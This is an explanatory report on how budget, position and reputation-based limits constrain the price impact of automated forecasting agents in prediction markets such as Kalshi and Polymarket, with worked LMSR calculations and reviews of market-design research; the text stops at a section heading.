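# Limiting the Influence of Automated Forecasting Agents on Prediction Markets

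## How a trade moves the price, and what automated agents do in these markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on whether a stated event happens, such as a candidate winning an election or a central bank cutting interest rates. People read the trading price as a running estimate of the event's probability. The two largest venues are Kalshi, a US exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain. Together they handled nearly $24 billion of trading in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026). Volume then doubled between May and July, and *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of that growth to sports.

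Software places a large part of the orders. Much of it reacts to prices without estimating the probability of the event. In this report, a "forecasting agent" is software that does estimate that probability and trades on the estimate without a person approving each order. An agent's influence is how far it moves the market price from where the price would otherwise be, and for how long. A change that other traders reverse within a minute is a nuisance, but one that lasts a week can mislead everyone who relies on the price. Limits on agents are meant to contain this influence. They also have a drawback, because an agent that is right improves the price by moving it.

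### A contract that pays one dollar

The basic instrument is a binary contract. A YES contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not; a NO contract pays the reverse. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) uses a single trader to explain why the price can be read as a probability. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects a YES contract to pay 70 cents on average, so they expect to profit by buying at any price below 70 cents and selling at any price above it. Trading stops moving the price when the remaining traders see nothing worth buying or selling, so the price is a collective estimate.

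The argument assumes that traders care only about expected profit. Real traders also face fees, dislike large losses and have to leave money tied up until the event resolves. Their wealth varies greatly, and larger trades move the price more. A trader with $100,000 and a bad forecast can outweigh many traders with $100 and good forecasts, at least until a well-funded trader notices the error and trades against it.

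### Order books

Kalshi and Polymarket both run order books, which are lists of standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. A maker posts an offer and waits, and a taker accepts an offer already on the list. Participants trade with each other, and the venue only matches them.

Unusually, Polymarket can match two buyers without a seller, as *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri, Kiffer and colleagues, 2025) describes. If one user bids 60 cents for YES and another bids 40 cents for NO, the two bids add up to a dollar. The exchange takes the dollar as collateral, creates one contract of each kind and gives each buyer the one they bid for.

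How far an order moves the price depends on how much is on offer near the current price, which traders call depth. Suppose the best bid for YES is 59 cents and the cheapest offers are 200 contracts at 61 cents, 300 at 62 and 500 at 65. A trader who buys 500 contracts at once pays $308 and clears the first two offers. The midpoint between the best bid and best offer rises from 60 to 62 cents. Other traders may then bring it back down by posting new offers at 61, or they may conclude that the buyer knows something and leave it at 62.

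*Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, 2026) reports that patchy trading gives orders an outsize effect on price in contracts about financial events. Fees also slow trading a little. The Kalshi fee schedule supplied to the trading agent in *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) charges a taker 7% of price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract, and a maker a quarter of that.

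### Automated market makers and the LMSR

An order book with few participants may have no offers at all. An automated market maker is a program that solves this by always quoting a price, which it adjusts by a fixed formula as people trade. Polymarket began with one that used a fixed-product formula and switched to an order book in late 2022 (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026, *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*). The most studied formula, however, is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which the economist Robin Hanson devised. It lets traders calculate exactly what it costs to move a price.

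Let y be the number of YES contracts that traders hold and n the number of NO contracts. The LMSR keeps a running total, the cost function:

C(y, n) = b · ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader who buys contracts pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of the next sliver of a YES contract is the slope of C in the y direction:

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The NO price is 1 − p, so the two prices sum to a dollar. The operator chooses the liquidity parameter, b, in advance.

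The cost of a price move follows in a few steps. The price formula gives 1 − p = e^(n/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)). The sum inside the logarithm therefore equals e^(n/b) / (1 − p), and the cost function becomes C = n − b · ln(1 − p). Buying YES leaves n unchanged. Moving the price up from p0 to p thus costs

b · ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p))

and pushing it down from p0 to p, by buying NO, costs b · ln(p0 / p). If the event happens, the trader who pushed the price up ends with a profit of b · ln(p / p0), which is the payoff that Chen and Vaughan derive. If it does not, the trader loses the whole outlay. With b = 1000, the value in every example from here on, moves up from an even price look like this (rounded to the dollar):

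| Price move | Cost | YES contracts bought | Profit if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | $20 | 40 | $20 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | $223 | 405 | $182 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | $916 | 1,386 | $470 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | $1,609 | 2,197 | $588 |
| 0.50 to 0.99 | $3,912 | 4,595 | $683 |

Pushing the price close to 1 is expensive, and pushing it all the way to 1 would cost an infinite amount, but the possible profit levels off.

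That ceiling on profit is also the operator's worst loss. If the event happens, the traders' profits add up to b · ln(last price / first price), because the prices in between cancel out. A market that opens at 0.50 can close no higher than 1, so the operator never loses more than b · ln 2, or $693, which is in effect the most it pays for the forecast. Doubling b would double the maximum loss to $1,386 and double the cost of every price move, so an operator who wants a price that is harder to move has to put up more money.

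Moving a price can take much more money than the trader should expect to lose. Suppose the correct probability is 0.50 and a trader spends $223 to move the price to 0.60. The trader has an even chance of winning $182 or losing the $223, so the expected loss is only about $20. If nobody responds, a modest distortion is therefore cheap on average for anyone with the capital to make it. Holding the price at 0.60 costs more if other traders sell it back down, because each correction requires another purchase.

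Under this rule, a trader who considers only the current trade maximizes expected profit by moving the price exactly to their own probability. A forecasting agent with enough money and no limit therefore replaces the market price with its own forecast, regardless of what earlier traders knew. A budget limit stops the agent before the price reaches its forecast.

### Arbitrage, market making and trading on forecasts

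Arbitrage, which exploits inconsistent prices, is the best-documented automated activity. If three candidates are the only possible winners and their YES contracts cost 40, 30 and 25 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 95 cents, and exactly one of them will pay a dollar. The trader earns 5 cents without having to predict the winner, and the purchases push the sum of the three prices back towards a dollar.

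Saguillo and colleagues calculated that arbitrageurs made $39,587,585 on Polymarket in markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025, a figure widely reported in the press as about $40 million. They excluded bids below $2, grouped each account's remaining trades into windows of about an hour, and looked for combinations guaranteed to pay more than they cost. About $10.6 million came from trades in the YES and NO sides of a single question, and about $29 million came from combinations across the outcomes of one event. Arbitrage between separate but logically linked markets made less than $100,000. The most successful account made $2.0 million over 4,049 transactions, and the top ten accounts together made roughly a fifth of the total.

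The study behind this number did not sort accounts into bots and people, though it notes "bot-like behaviour" among some very large players because of how many bids they placed. Its method also counts a trade as arbitrage even if the trader skipped unlikely outcomes, and fills in an estimated price for the missing contracts, so some of the "arbitrage" carried real risk.

Gebele and colleagues recounted the same twelve months under stricter rules and got $291,424, less than 1% of the earlier $40 million. They counted a trade only if the account assembled a full set of outcomes within ten minutes, or bought contracts and converted them through Polymarket's own conversion program within about ten seconds. They excluded YES-plus-NO trades in a single question because, they reasoned, Polymarket shows one order book from two sides. They attribute the gap to the two studies measuring different things,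 which seems right, since someone who builds a position over forty minutes counts only in the earlier study. Still, the $40 million is better read as a loose upper estimate than as a measured profit, and certainly not as the earnings of bots.

Arbitrage in these markets does not seem to be purely a race. Chepkova (2026) writes in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* that many opportunities last only milliseconds, but of 624 episodes of inconsistent prices that Gebele and colleagues timed in spring 2026, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. The rest had a median duration of about 16 seconds. Inconsistencies clustered where Polymarket offers no way to cash in before the event resolves, so some of them persist because traders would have to wait for their money.

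Another strategy does depend on speed. A bot watches a faster source and buys on Polymarket before the price there catches up. Chepkova describes an account that reportedly turned $300 into more than $400,000 within a month by trading 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts in response to price changes on the large crypto exchanges.

Market makers post offers to buy and sell at the same time and earn the difference between the two prices. On an order book, their quotes largely make up the price, so their presence determines how hard it is for others to move it. *Will Kalshi and Polymarket win over prop shops?* (Baird-Remba, 2026) names Jump Trading and Susquehanna among the few established trading firms taking part and reports that most others are holding off. Market making is nonetheless concentrated. In the *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), the top 1% of maker accounts supply 84.1% of maker volume,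 compared with 69.7% for the top 1% of takers.

Trading on forecasts is the newest of these activities and the only one in which the software's own forecasts affect the price. Polystrat, made by Valory, trades on Polymarket around the clock on its user's behalf. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) notes that in May 2026 the retail broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts to automate trading. That description covers trading in general, not event contracts in particular. Such services matter more for who can run an agent than for what agents do now, because a customer no longer needs to build a trading system to have a language model place bets.

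### How much of the trading is automated

Polymarket's public ledger makes it possible to estimate how much of its trading is automated. Bitquery's *How much of Polymarket is bots?* covers 2.3 million accounts and 1.65 billion trades and classifies accounts by the hours in which they trade. About 1 in 200 accounts trade in every hour of the day, and they place more than six in ten trades. A Bloomberg News analysis used different criteria and found that apparent bots make up 5% of accounts and 75% of volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. The two estimates differ tenfold on the share of accounts that are bots but agree fairly well on bots' share of activity. Most trading on Polymarket is therefore probably automated, though both figures are rough.

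Bloomberg also found that a tiny group of apparent bots took most of the winnings while everyone else together lost $131 million, according to The Edge Singapore. There is less evidence for the often-quoted claim that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts are bots, which *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots* (Jeff, 2026) attributes to one person's inspection of the leaderboard.

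Heavy trading does not imply profit. Pew Research Center followed 11,989 Polymarket accounts for six weeks in 2026. The median account made 46 trades, while 11% made 1,000 or more. Of those very active accounts, 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% gained that much. (The sample came from recent trades in ten busy events, so it probably overstates how common heavy traders are.)

Nobody outside Kalshi can do the same calculation for that exchange, because its public trade data carry no user identifiers, as *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) points out. The available evidence is about how concentrated trading is. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that traders with more than 100 trades account for 93% of volume, and *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that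 the largest 1% of Polymarket accounts make up 79.2% of the amount traded. These figures don't measure automation, because a wealthy person with strong views would also be counted among the largest traders.

Trading volume is an unreliable measure because some traders buy from and sell to themselves to inflate activity, which is called wash trading. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate by Columbia researchers that such trades made up 45% of Polymarket's sports trading and 17% of its election trading. The *Polymarket-v1 Database* shows a median wash share of zero in every category, so either most wash trading occurs in a minority of markets or the two methods give different results. The bot figures also include human money, since some trading tools let ordinary users copy an automated account's bets, according to ChainCatcher, which carried Jeff's article.

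Trading volume is a poor measure of influence on the price. Protos' *Suspicious Kalshi bot shuts down amid wash trading claims* describes a bot that bought a contract at two tenths of a cent and sold it at one tenth, every four seconds, for almost two months. It made a great many trades but barely moved the price. One large order in a thin market moves the price much more. None of these counts separates forecasting agents from arbitrage bots or market makers, and the share of trading based on machine forecasts is unknown. An account's trading hours show that software is at work, but not what the software is computing.

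### Reasons for a limit, kinds of limit, and who can set one

An agent may be confidently wrong. In the laboratory markets that Galanis ran with language models as the only traders, some prices settled near certainty on the wrong answer. On the LMSR, an agent that believes the probability is 0.95 when it is really 0.50 will spend $2,303 to move the price from 0.50 to 0.95, and will lose $830 of that on average. The losses eventually discipline the agent or its owner, but until then the price misleads the people who read it.

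Another risk is that an agent's owner wants the price to be wrong. A manipulator is a trader who is willing to lose money to push the price up or down for reasons outside the market, perhaps to make a candidate look like the favourite. The danger grows with the manipulator's capital, and traders with far more capital than the rest of the market are called whales. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from venues such as the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, which limited each trader's exposure to a few thousand dollars at most. One platform has since announced that it can take single trades of up to $100 million, and the earlier evidence may not apply to markets of that kind.

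Many agents may also make the same mistake at once. If thousands of customers connect agents that run on a handful of models, trades caused by a shared flaw can look like agreement among thousands of independent people. Each agent can trade honestly, in small amounts and well within its own limit, while the group moves the price a long way. This possibility is the hardest to address with limits on individual traders, and copy-trading tools already produce a version of it.

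The limits themselves are easy to define:

- A budget limit caps the money a trader can lose in one market or over a period.
- A position limit caps the number or value of contracts a trader may hold in one market.
- A price-change limit caps how far one trade may move the price.
- A record-linked budget grows when an agent's past forecasts have done well and shrinks when they have done badly.
- A risk gate is fixed code that checks every proposed order against set limits and can reject it whatever the model says. It enforces the other limits and adds no cap of its own.

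An exchange can apply any of the caps because every order passes through it, but it often cannot tell who is behind an account. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one person may use several Polymarket wallets and several people may share one, so a cap per wallet works only to the extent that the exchange knows who owns each wallet. A regulator can require every exchange under its authority to adopt a rule, and can punish people who split their trading to evade it, but it cannot do either outside its jurisdiction.

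The agent's owner can see the forecast behind each order and the agent's positions on every venue at once, which neither of them can. The owner can put limits into the trading layer, the part of the agent that turns a forecast into an order. These limits protect against the agent's errors but not against manipulation, because an owner who wanted to manipulate the market would have to limit himself.

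It also matters whether the owner sets an agent's limit in code or in its instructions. In January 2026, Arora and Malpani tested agents on replayed Kalshi data. A baseline that traded at random was capped in code at 10 contracts per market, a limit its own decisions could not override. A small language model, gpt-4.1-nano, was only advised in its instructions not to put more than 20% of its money in one position. Each started each of four events with $1,000. In total, the random trader bought and sold 83 contracts and lost $5.13, while the language model traded 2,077 and lost $110.62. The two differed in far more than their limits, however, and the model was weak even by the standards of the time.

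## What a cap on budget or position does to an agent's price impact

A cap on an agent can limit either its budget, in money, or its position, in contracts. Under the LMSR, the effect of either cap on the price can be calculated exactly, and the two effects are very different when the event is unlikely.

### How far a capped trader can move the price

Moving the price up from p0 to p costs b · ln((1 − p0) / (1 − p)), all of it at risk, so a trader with a budget limit of B can keep buying until the cost equals B. Solving for p gives the highest price within reach:

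p = 1 − (1 − p0) · e^(−B/b)

A trader who spends the whole budget on YES closes the same share of the gap between the price and 1, wherever the price starts. With b = 1000, a $200 budget closes 18.1% of the gap. Spending the budget on NO closes the same share of the gap between the price and 0, so the lowest price the trader can reach is p0 · e^(−B/b).

For a position limit it is easier to work with odds. Dividing the YES price by the NO price gives p / (1 − p) = e^((y − n)/b), and taking logarithms gives

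ln(p / (1 − p)) = (y − n) / b

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the event, which is 0 at a price of 0.50, about 2.2 at 0.90 and about −2.9 at 0.05. Buying q YES contracts adds q to y and so raises the log-odds by q/b, whatever the starting price. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) uses an equivalent form of the LMSR with one number for the net contracts outstanding.

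For a trader who starts with no contracts and buys YES up to the limit, the formulas give:

| Limit | Starting price | Highest price | Contracts bought | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.50 | 0.591 | 367 | $200 |
| $200 | 0.05 | 0.222 | 1,692 | $200 |
| 200 contracts | 0.50 | 0.550 | 200 | $105 |
| 200 contracts | 0.05 | 0.060 | 200 | $11 |

The trader can more than quadruple the price of the unlikely event under the money cap, but can raise it by only one cent under the contract cap.

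The difference comes from how many contracts a dollar buys. One contract moves the price by about p(1 − p)/b, which is small when p is near 0. But a dollar buys about 1/p contracts, so it moves the price by about (1 − p)/b. At a price of 0.05, a contract has about a fifth of the effect it has at 0.50, while a dollar has nearly twice the effect. Similarly, on an order book, $200 buys 400 contracts at 50 cents or 4,000 at 5 cents, so it clears many more of the standing offers at the lower price.

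The money cap also makes it harder for others to correct the price. Once a mistaken agent has pushed the unlikely event to 0.222, bringing it back to 0.05 means spending $1,492 on NO contracts for a profit of at most $200. If everyone has the same $200 limit, that takes eight sceptics. Under a limit of 200 contracts, one sceptic can exactly reverse the agent's purchase by buying 200 NO contracts. The problem is specific to unlikely events. In the even market, one sceptic with $200 can push the price from 0.591 down to 0.484, which is below its level before the agent traded.

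### What the caps prevent and what they cost

The money cap looks better when forecasts are judged by log loss, a standard penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. Abernethy, Kutty and colleagues (2014), in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, prove that the log loss an uninformed trader adds to the market's forecasts cannot exceed the trader's initial budget. In the LMSR, each dollar the trader loses corresponds to 1/b of extra log loss, so a $200 limit allows at most 0.2. If the event does not happen, both agents have raised the log loss by 0.2, from 0.051 to 0.251 for the agent that pushed the price from 0.05 to 0.222, and from 0.693 to 0.893 for the one that pushed it from 0.50 to 0.591.

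How useful this guarantee is depends on how people use the price. It helps someone who averages the accuracy of thousands of forecasts, but it does little for a company that buys insurance whenever the market price implies a risk above 10%, because $200 is enough to push the price past that threshold.

A manipulator pays more, on average, to distort the price of an unlikely event. If the correct probability is 0.05, pushing the price to 0.222 has an expected cost of $115. If it is 0.50, pushing the price to 0.591 has an expected cost of about $17. The contract cap reduces these costs to $1 and $5 only because it allows much smaller distortions.

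The same caps also constrain an agent that is right. Suppose an agent reads some news before anyone else and correctly concludes that a 5-cent contract should trade at 30 cents. To move the price that far, it would have to buy 2,097 contracts for a total of $305. With a $200 budget cap, it can move the price to 22.2 cents, more than two-thirds of the way, but with a 200-contract cap it can only reach 6.0 cents. The contract cap protects the prices of unlikely events from large errors, but it also blocks large corrections.

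A money cap is also a poor way to limit how many contracts an agent holds. This matters in the markets that Freeman and colleagues study, where some traders also vote on how the market should resolve, because a voter's incentive to lie grows with the number of contracts held, whatever they cost. Under their fee rule, a buyer pays a fraction f of the price and a seller pays the same fraction of 1 minus the price, so selling is pointless when the price is below f/(1 + f), or about 2 cents for a 2% fee. When b is 1000, a trader with a budget B of $200 who buys once, starting from that floor, gets about 2,500 contracts. A trader who instead buys a few contracts each time the price returns to the floor could accumulate up to B(1 + f)/f, or 10,200.

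Both formulas depend on the ratio of the cap to b. In a market with b = 100, a $200 budget moves the price from 0.50 to 0.932. A smaller b also means a smaller subsidy, so a platform that applies the same dollar limit to all its markets protects the least subsidized ones least.

### Budgets add up

Suppose instead that five agents, each with $200, trade one after another in a market that starts at 0.50, and that all of them believe the event is very likely. Each closes 18.1% of the remaining gap between the price and 1, so the price rises to 0.591, 0.665, 0.726, 0.775 and finally 0.816. A single agent with $1,000 would also move the price to 0.816, because multiplying five factors of e^(−0.2) gives e^(−1).

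*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) calls a market budget additive if two traders with the same belief and budgets B and B′, trading in turn, always end at the same prices as one trader with budget B + B′. The paper shows that every yes/no market run by an automated market maker of the usual kind is budget additive, whatever the formula. Position limits add up in the same way under the LMSR. Five agents who each buy 200 contracts together raise the log-odds by 1, which takes the price from 0.50 to 0.731.

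With more than two outcomes, additivity depends on the market maker's formula and on what the contracts pay. A trader can lose different amounts in different outcomes, and the budget has to cover the largest possible loss. Devanur and colleagues plot each outcome as a point whose coordinates are the payoffs of the contracts, and trace the path that prices take towards a trader's belief as the budget grows. At each stage, the trader's loss has reached the limit in some of the outcomes, and prices move at right angles to that set of outcomes. The formula determines how the angles are measured.

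They prove that additivity holds if the angles between this direction and the remaining outcomes are never obtuse. In that case, the set of outcomes where the budget binds can only shrink as prices approach the belief, and a second trader continues along the path from where the first stopped. They conjecture that the condition is also necessary.

The LMSR's profit formula shows more directly why budgets add up. With any number of outcomes, as in a yes/no market, a trader makes b · ln(new price of i / old price of i) if outcome i happens. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) describes this profit as the score of the new prices minus the score of the old ones. A trader with budget B can therefore reduce an outcome's price to no lower than e^(−B/b) times its previous value. When two traders with the same belief trade in turn, their reductions multiply, which is the same as adding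 their budgets.

Devanur and colleagues extend this to the log-partition cost function, which generalizes the LMSR to contracts that pay amounts other than $0 and $1. Budgets still add up if the outcomes' payoffs are affinely independent, meaning that no outcome's payoffs can be written as a combination of the others' with weights that sum to 1. Budgets also add up across separate questions that each have their own LMSR, a setup they described as the de facto industry standard at the time.

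The main alternative is the quadratic rule, which bases payments on squared distances between prices and outcomes. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (2012) gives the operator's maximum loss as b(N − 1)/N for N outcomes, which is smaller than the b · ln N of the logarithmic rule. The abstract of the paper by Devanur and colleagues says without qualification that the quadratic rule is not budget additive, but their theorems show that it is additive when there is one ordinary contract per outcome, and also for a set of separate yes/no questions. Additivity can fail when the payoffs form an obtuse angle.

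Their example has two contracts and three outcomes, in which the contracts pay (0, 0), (1.8, 0) or (6, 4.2). Prices start at (2.7, 0.9), and every trader believes they should be (2.7, 1.8). One trader with a budget of 1.215 can move prices all the way to (2.7, 1.8). Three traders with budgets of 0.09, 0.56 and 0.565, which also total 1.215, can move them only to about (2.56, 1.71). If the contracts pay (0, 0), the first of the three gains 0.45 and the other two lose their full budgets. A single trader could use that gain to offset the later losses, but separate traders must each cover their own worst case.

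Even here the three small traders get most of the way, so non-additivity would not be much of a safeguard against a group.

### Crowds, copies and duplicate accounts

Additivity helps honest traders. If a thousand people have all read the same poll, a tight limit on each barely hurts the market's accuracy, because together they can still move the price to the level the poll implies. The limit reduces accuracy mainly when only one or two traders have the information. Devanur and colleagues speculate that additivity also makes it easier to choose b, because an operator can estimate the total money that will arrive without considering how traders divide it among themselves.

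The same arithmetic applies to copies of one forecasting agent. An uncapped agent that mistakes a 50% event for a 95% one needs $2,303 to bring the price to 0.95, so twelve customers running copies of it with $200 each can move the price just as far. Lowering the limit to $100 would only raise the number of copies needed to 24, a small obstacle for a service with thousands of customers. Traders who do not share the model's flaw prevent the error by betting against it, and a tight limit leaves each of them with less money to do so.

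A manipulator can produce the same effect deliberately by opening several accounts. The number needed depends on the kind of cap:

| Price move | Accounts with $200 each | Accounts with 200 contracts each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.05 to 0.50 | 4 | 15 |

The contract cap is again harder to evade on the unlikely event, but fifteen accounts are not many if accounts are free to open and nobody checks who owns them. This follows from the formulas, not from any known case of evasion.

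Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) examines it on derivatives exchanges, which sometimes force traders to close positions to cover other traders' losses. A rule for these closures is Sybil resistant if splitting one account into several, with the same total position and money, cannot reduce how much the owner has to close. One such rule is based on leverage, the size of a position relative to the money behind it. However the owner splits an account, at least one of the new accounts has leverage at least as high as the original's.

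A fixed cap of $200 or 200 contracts per account fails such a test, so it depends on identity checks to stop traders from splitting their money across accounts. Those checks do nothing about the twelve customers with copies of the same agent, because they are twelve different people. A cap defined as a percentage of the account's money would pass the test, since splitting an account leaves the total allowance unchanged. But it would let a very wealthy trader have far more influence than anyone else, which is usually what the cap was meant to prevent.

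### Markets with more than two outcomes

In a yes/no market, a budget limit reduces how far an agent moves the price but does not change the direction. Fortnow and Sami (2012) show in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* that this does not hold with three or more outcomes. Under any smooth scoring rule that meets a mild technical condition, a budget-limited trader's most profitable trade sometimes does not move prices straight towards the trader's belief.

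This happens, for example, in an LMSR market with b = 1000 and three candidates, X, Y and Z, each starting at one-third. An agent with $200 believes their chances are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Its budget lets it reduce any candidate's price by at most 18.1%, to 0.273. If it moved prices straight towards its belief, it would have to stop when Z reached 0.273, with Y at 0.299 and X at 0.428, and it would expect to make $134. If it instead spent everything on X, it would expect to make $157, and X would rise to 0.454 while Y and Z each fell to 0.273.

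Anyone reading the prices would conclude that Y and Z are equally likely, although the agent thinks Y is twice as likely as Z. An agent with the opposite view of Y and Z would have made the same trade, and so would one that gave X a 90% chance. Fortnow and Sami prove that from any starting prices strictly between 0 and 1, there is some budget at which a range of beliefs leads to the same trade. Later traders then can't work out what the agent believed, even if they know its budget.

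The proof that prices cannot always move straight towards the trader's belief is by contradiction. Suppose they always did, and take a trade where the budget binds only in outcome X. The trader could make small adjustments that exchange profit in outcome Y for profit in outcome Z without changing the loss in X. If the trade is the best one, no such adjustment can help, so the final prices alone determine the ratio between the trader's probabilities for Y and Z. Now take two traders who have different starting prices and different beliefs, but the same midpoint between start and belief. With a suitable budget, each trader's best trade would end at that midpoint, so both would need the same ratio. But it is easy to choose beliefs with different ratios.

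The problem also arises when a trader has one budget for two independent yes/no questions, even if each question has its own scoring rule. An agent whose owner gives it a single bankroll for many markets is in a similar position. It has a reason to spend the money where it expects the highest return, so its trades reveal less about its other forecasts.

Fortnow and Sami propose a modified rule, the Scaled Scoring Mechanism, that removes the distortion. It works as follows:

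1. The operator calculates M, the most that any permitted change in the forecast could cost a trader. With the logarithmic rule, this requires keeping all probabilities some distance from 0.
2. The trader deposits a budget and reports a complete forecast, however far it is from the current one.
3. The mechanism divides the deposit by M, capping the result at 1, and moves the market forecast that fraction of the way to the reported one.
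4. When the event resolves, the trader receives the same fraction of the profit or loss that the ordinary rule would have assigned to the full move.

The fraction depends only on the deposit, so the trader cannot gain by misreporting the forecast. Fortnow and Sami prove that a trader who trades once does best by reporting their belief and budget honestly. The market forecast is a mixture of the previous forecast and the trader's belief, so a later trader who knows the deposit can work out the belief exactly. No trader can lose more than the deposit, and the operator's worst-case loss is no higher than under the ordinary rule.

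These properties come at the price of very small moves. If the three-candidate market keeps every probability at or above 0.01, M is $4,585, and a $200 deposit moves the forecast 4.4% of the way:

| | X | Y | Z | Agent's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | |
| Agent's belief | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | |
| Most profitable trade, ordinary LMSR | 0.454 | 0.273 | 0.273 | $157 |
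| Scaled Scoring Mechanism | 0.349 | 0.328 | 0.323 | $13 |

Fortnow and Sami acknowledge that a trader can never risk the whole budget, so each update is less informative than under the ordinary rule. They argue that this may be more than offset because later traders can infer earlier traders' beliefs. That seems plausible for software that reads every deposit and does the calculation, but less so for a member of the public who only looks at the current forecast. An expected profit of $13 is also a weak incentive to do research. The honesty result assumes that traders cannot deposit more than they have, which could fail if someone will lend them money against the trade.

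Abernethy and colleagues use a similar rule, but it measures the trader's partial move toward its belief in contracts rather than probabilities. In a yes/no market at 0.50, moving the price to 0.90 costs $1,609. An agent with $200 and a belief of 0.90 has about 12% of that amount, so it buys 12% of the contracts needed for the full move. This costs $146 and raises the price to 0.568, while spending the full $200 would raise it to 0.591. The agent loses much less influence than in the three-candidate example because the rule compares its budget with the cost of this move, not the most expensive move possible.

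Fortnow and Sami also prove that a trader cannot increase expected profit by dividing a fixed budget among several identities that report one after another. But a trader could still open several accounts to get around a cap. Five accounts with $200 each would move the three-candidate forecast 20.0% of the way to a shared belief, compared with 21.8% for one account with $1,000.

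## Budgets that grow and shrink with the agent's record

A fixed cap gives an agent with a thousand good forecasts the same limit as one that opened its account this morning. The alternative is to start every agent with a small budget and adjust it according to the agent's results. Markets already do this to some extent, because traders who win have more money for the next bet. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) worked out how well this process works when every trader sizes bets by the Kelly rule, in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*.

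### A market in which wealth follows accuracy

The rule is the Kelly bet, the stake that maximizes the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth if the bettor's probability is right. When YES is priced at m, a trader who believes the probability is p stakes the fraction (p − m) / (1 − m) of their wealth on YES if p is above m, or (m − p) / m on NO if p is below m.

This model has no market maker. Traders bet against each other at the one price where purchases of YES match purchases of NO, and each ignores their own effect on that price. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

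Suppose two agents have $500 each, and one believes an event has a probability of 0.8 while the other believes it is 0.4. The price is 0.60. The first agent stakes half its wealth, $250, on YES, and the second stakes a third, $167, on NO. Each gets 417 contracts, so the bets match. If the event happens, the first agent ends up with $667 and the second with $333, which are 2/3 and 1/3 of the total wealth. If they hold the same beliefs about the next question, its price will be 0.667.

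In general, when a question resolves, each agent's share is multiplied by the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the market gave to it. In the example, the multipliers are 0.8/0.6 and 0.4/0.6. Bayes' law gives the same result for someone who initially thinks each agent is equally likely to be the one with the right forecast, and then sees the event happen.

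Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 agents betting repeatedly on an event whose true probability was 0.5. The agents started with equal wealth, and each had a fixed belief about the probability, somewhere between 0 and 1. The price still closely followed the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened so far, because money kept moving to the agents whose beliefs fitted the results. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then the richest agents were those who believed the probability was about two-thirds.

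### What a small start costs and what it prevents

The multiplier leads directly to a guarantee about accuracy, again measured by log loss. Let L be the market's total log loss over all questions and A the agent's own. If the agent starts with a share w of the wealth, multiplying the ratios together gives it a final share of

w · e^(L − A)

No share can exceed 1, so the market's total log loss, L, exceeds the agent's, A, by at most ln(1/w), regardless of the number of questions or their outcomes. This is Beygelzimer and colleagues' main theorem about accuracy.

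We get a second bound by treating all the other traders as a single bettor with a share of 1 − w. Betting against the agent does not change how the others' wealth is divided among them, so their average belief is the price they would have set without the agent. The market's total log loss therefore exceeds what it would have been without the agent by at most ln(1/(1 − w)).

| Agent's starting share | Most the market can lose relative to the agent | Most it can lose relative to the other traders' own market |
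|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Starting an agent with a small share limits the harm if it is bad but delays its use if it is good. With a 1% share, a useless agent can add at most 0.010 to the market's total log loss, about the effect of lowering a single correct forecast from 0.80 to 0.792. If the agent is excellent, the small share can add up to 4.61 to the market's total loss, compared with relying on it fully from the start. The market would lose the same amount by giving a 1% chance to one event that then happened. This loss is minor when spread over a thousand questions but substantial over twenty.

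The length of the delay depends on how much better the agent forecasts than everyone else. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.80 to events that happen 80% of the time, while everyone else assigns 0.50. An agent that starts with 1% of the wealth will typically take about 24 questions to own half of it, and one that starts with 10% will take about 11. If the agent instead assigns 0.55 to events that happen 55% of the time, growing from 1% to half takes roughly 900 questions. Many agents with a real but small advantage would therefore never reach a useful size.

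*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) states the general rule behind these numbers. When agents bet into a common pool, the difference between two agents' growth rates equals the difference in how much information they have about the outcomes. The market odds cancel out because both agents face the same odds. The paper sets out to test this rule on populations of language models, with predictions fixed in advance.

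### Deposits, cautious bettors and open questions

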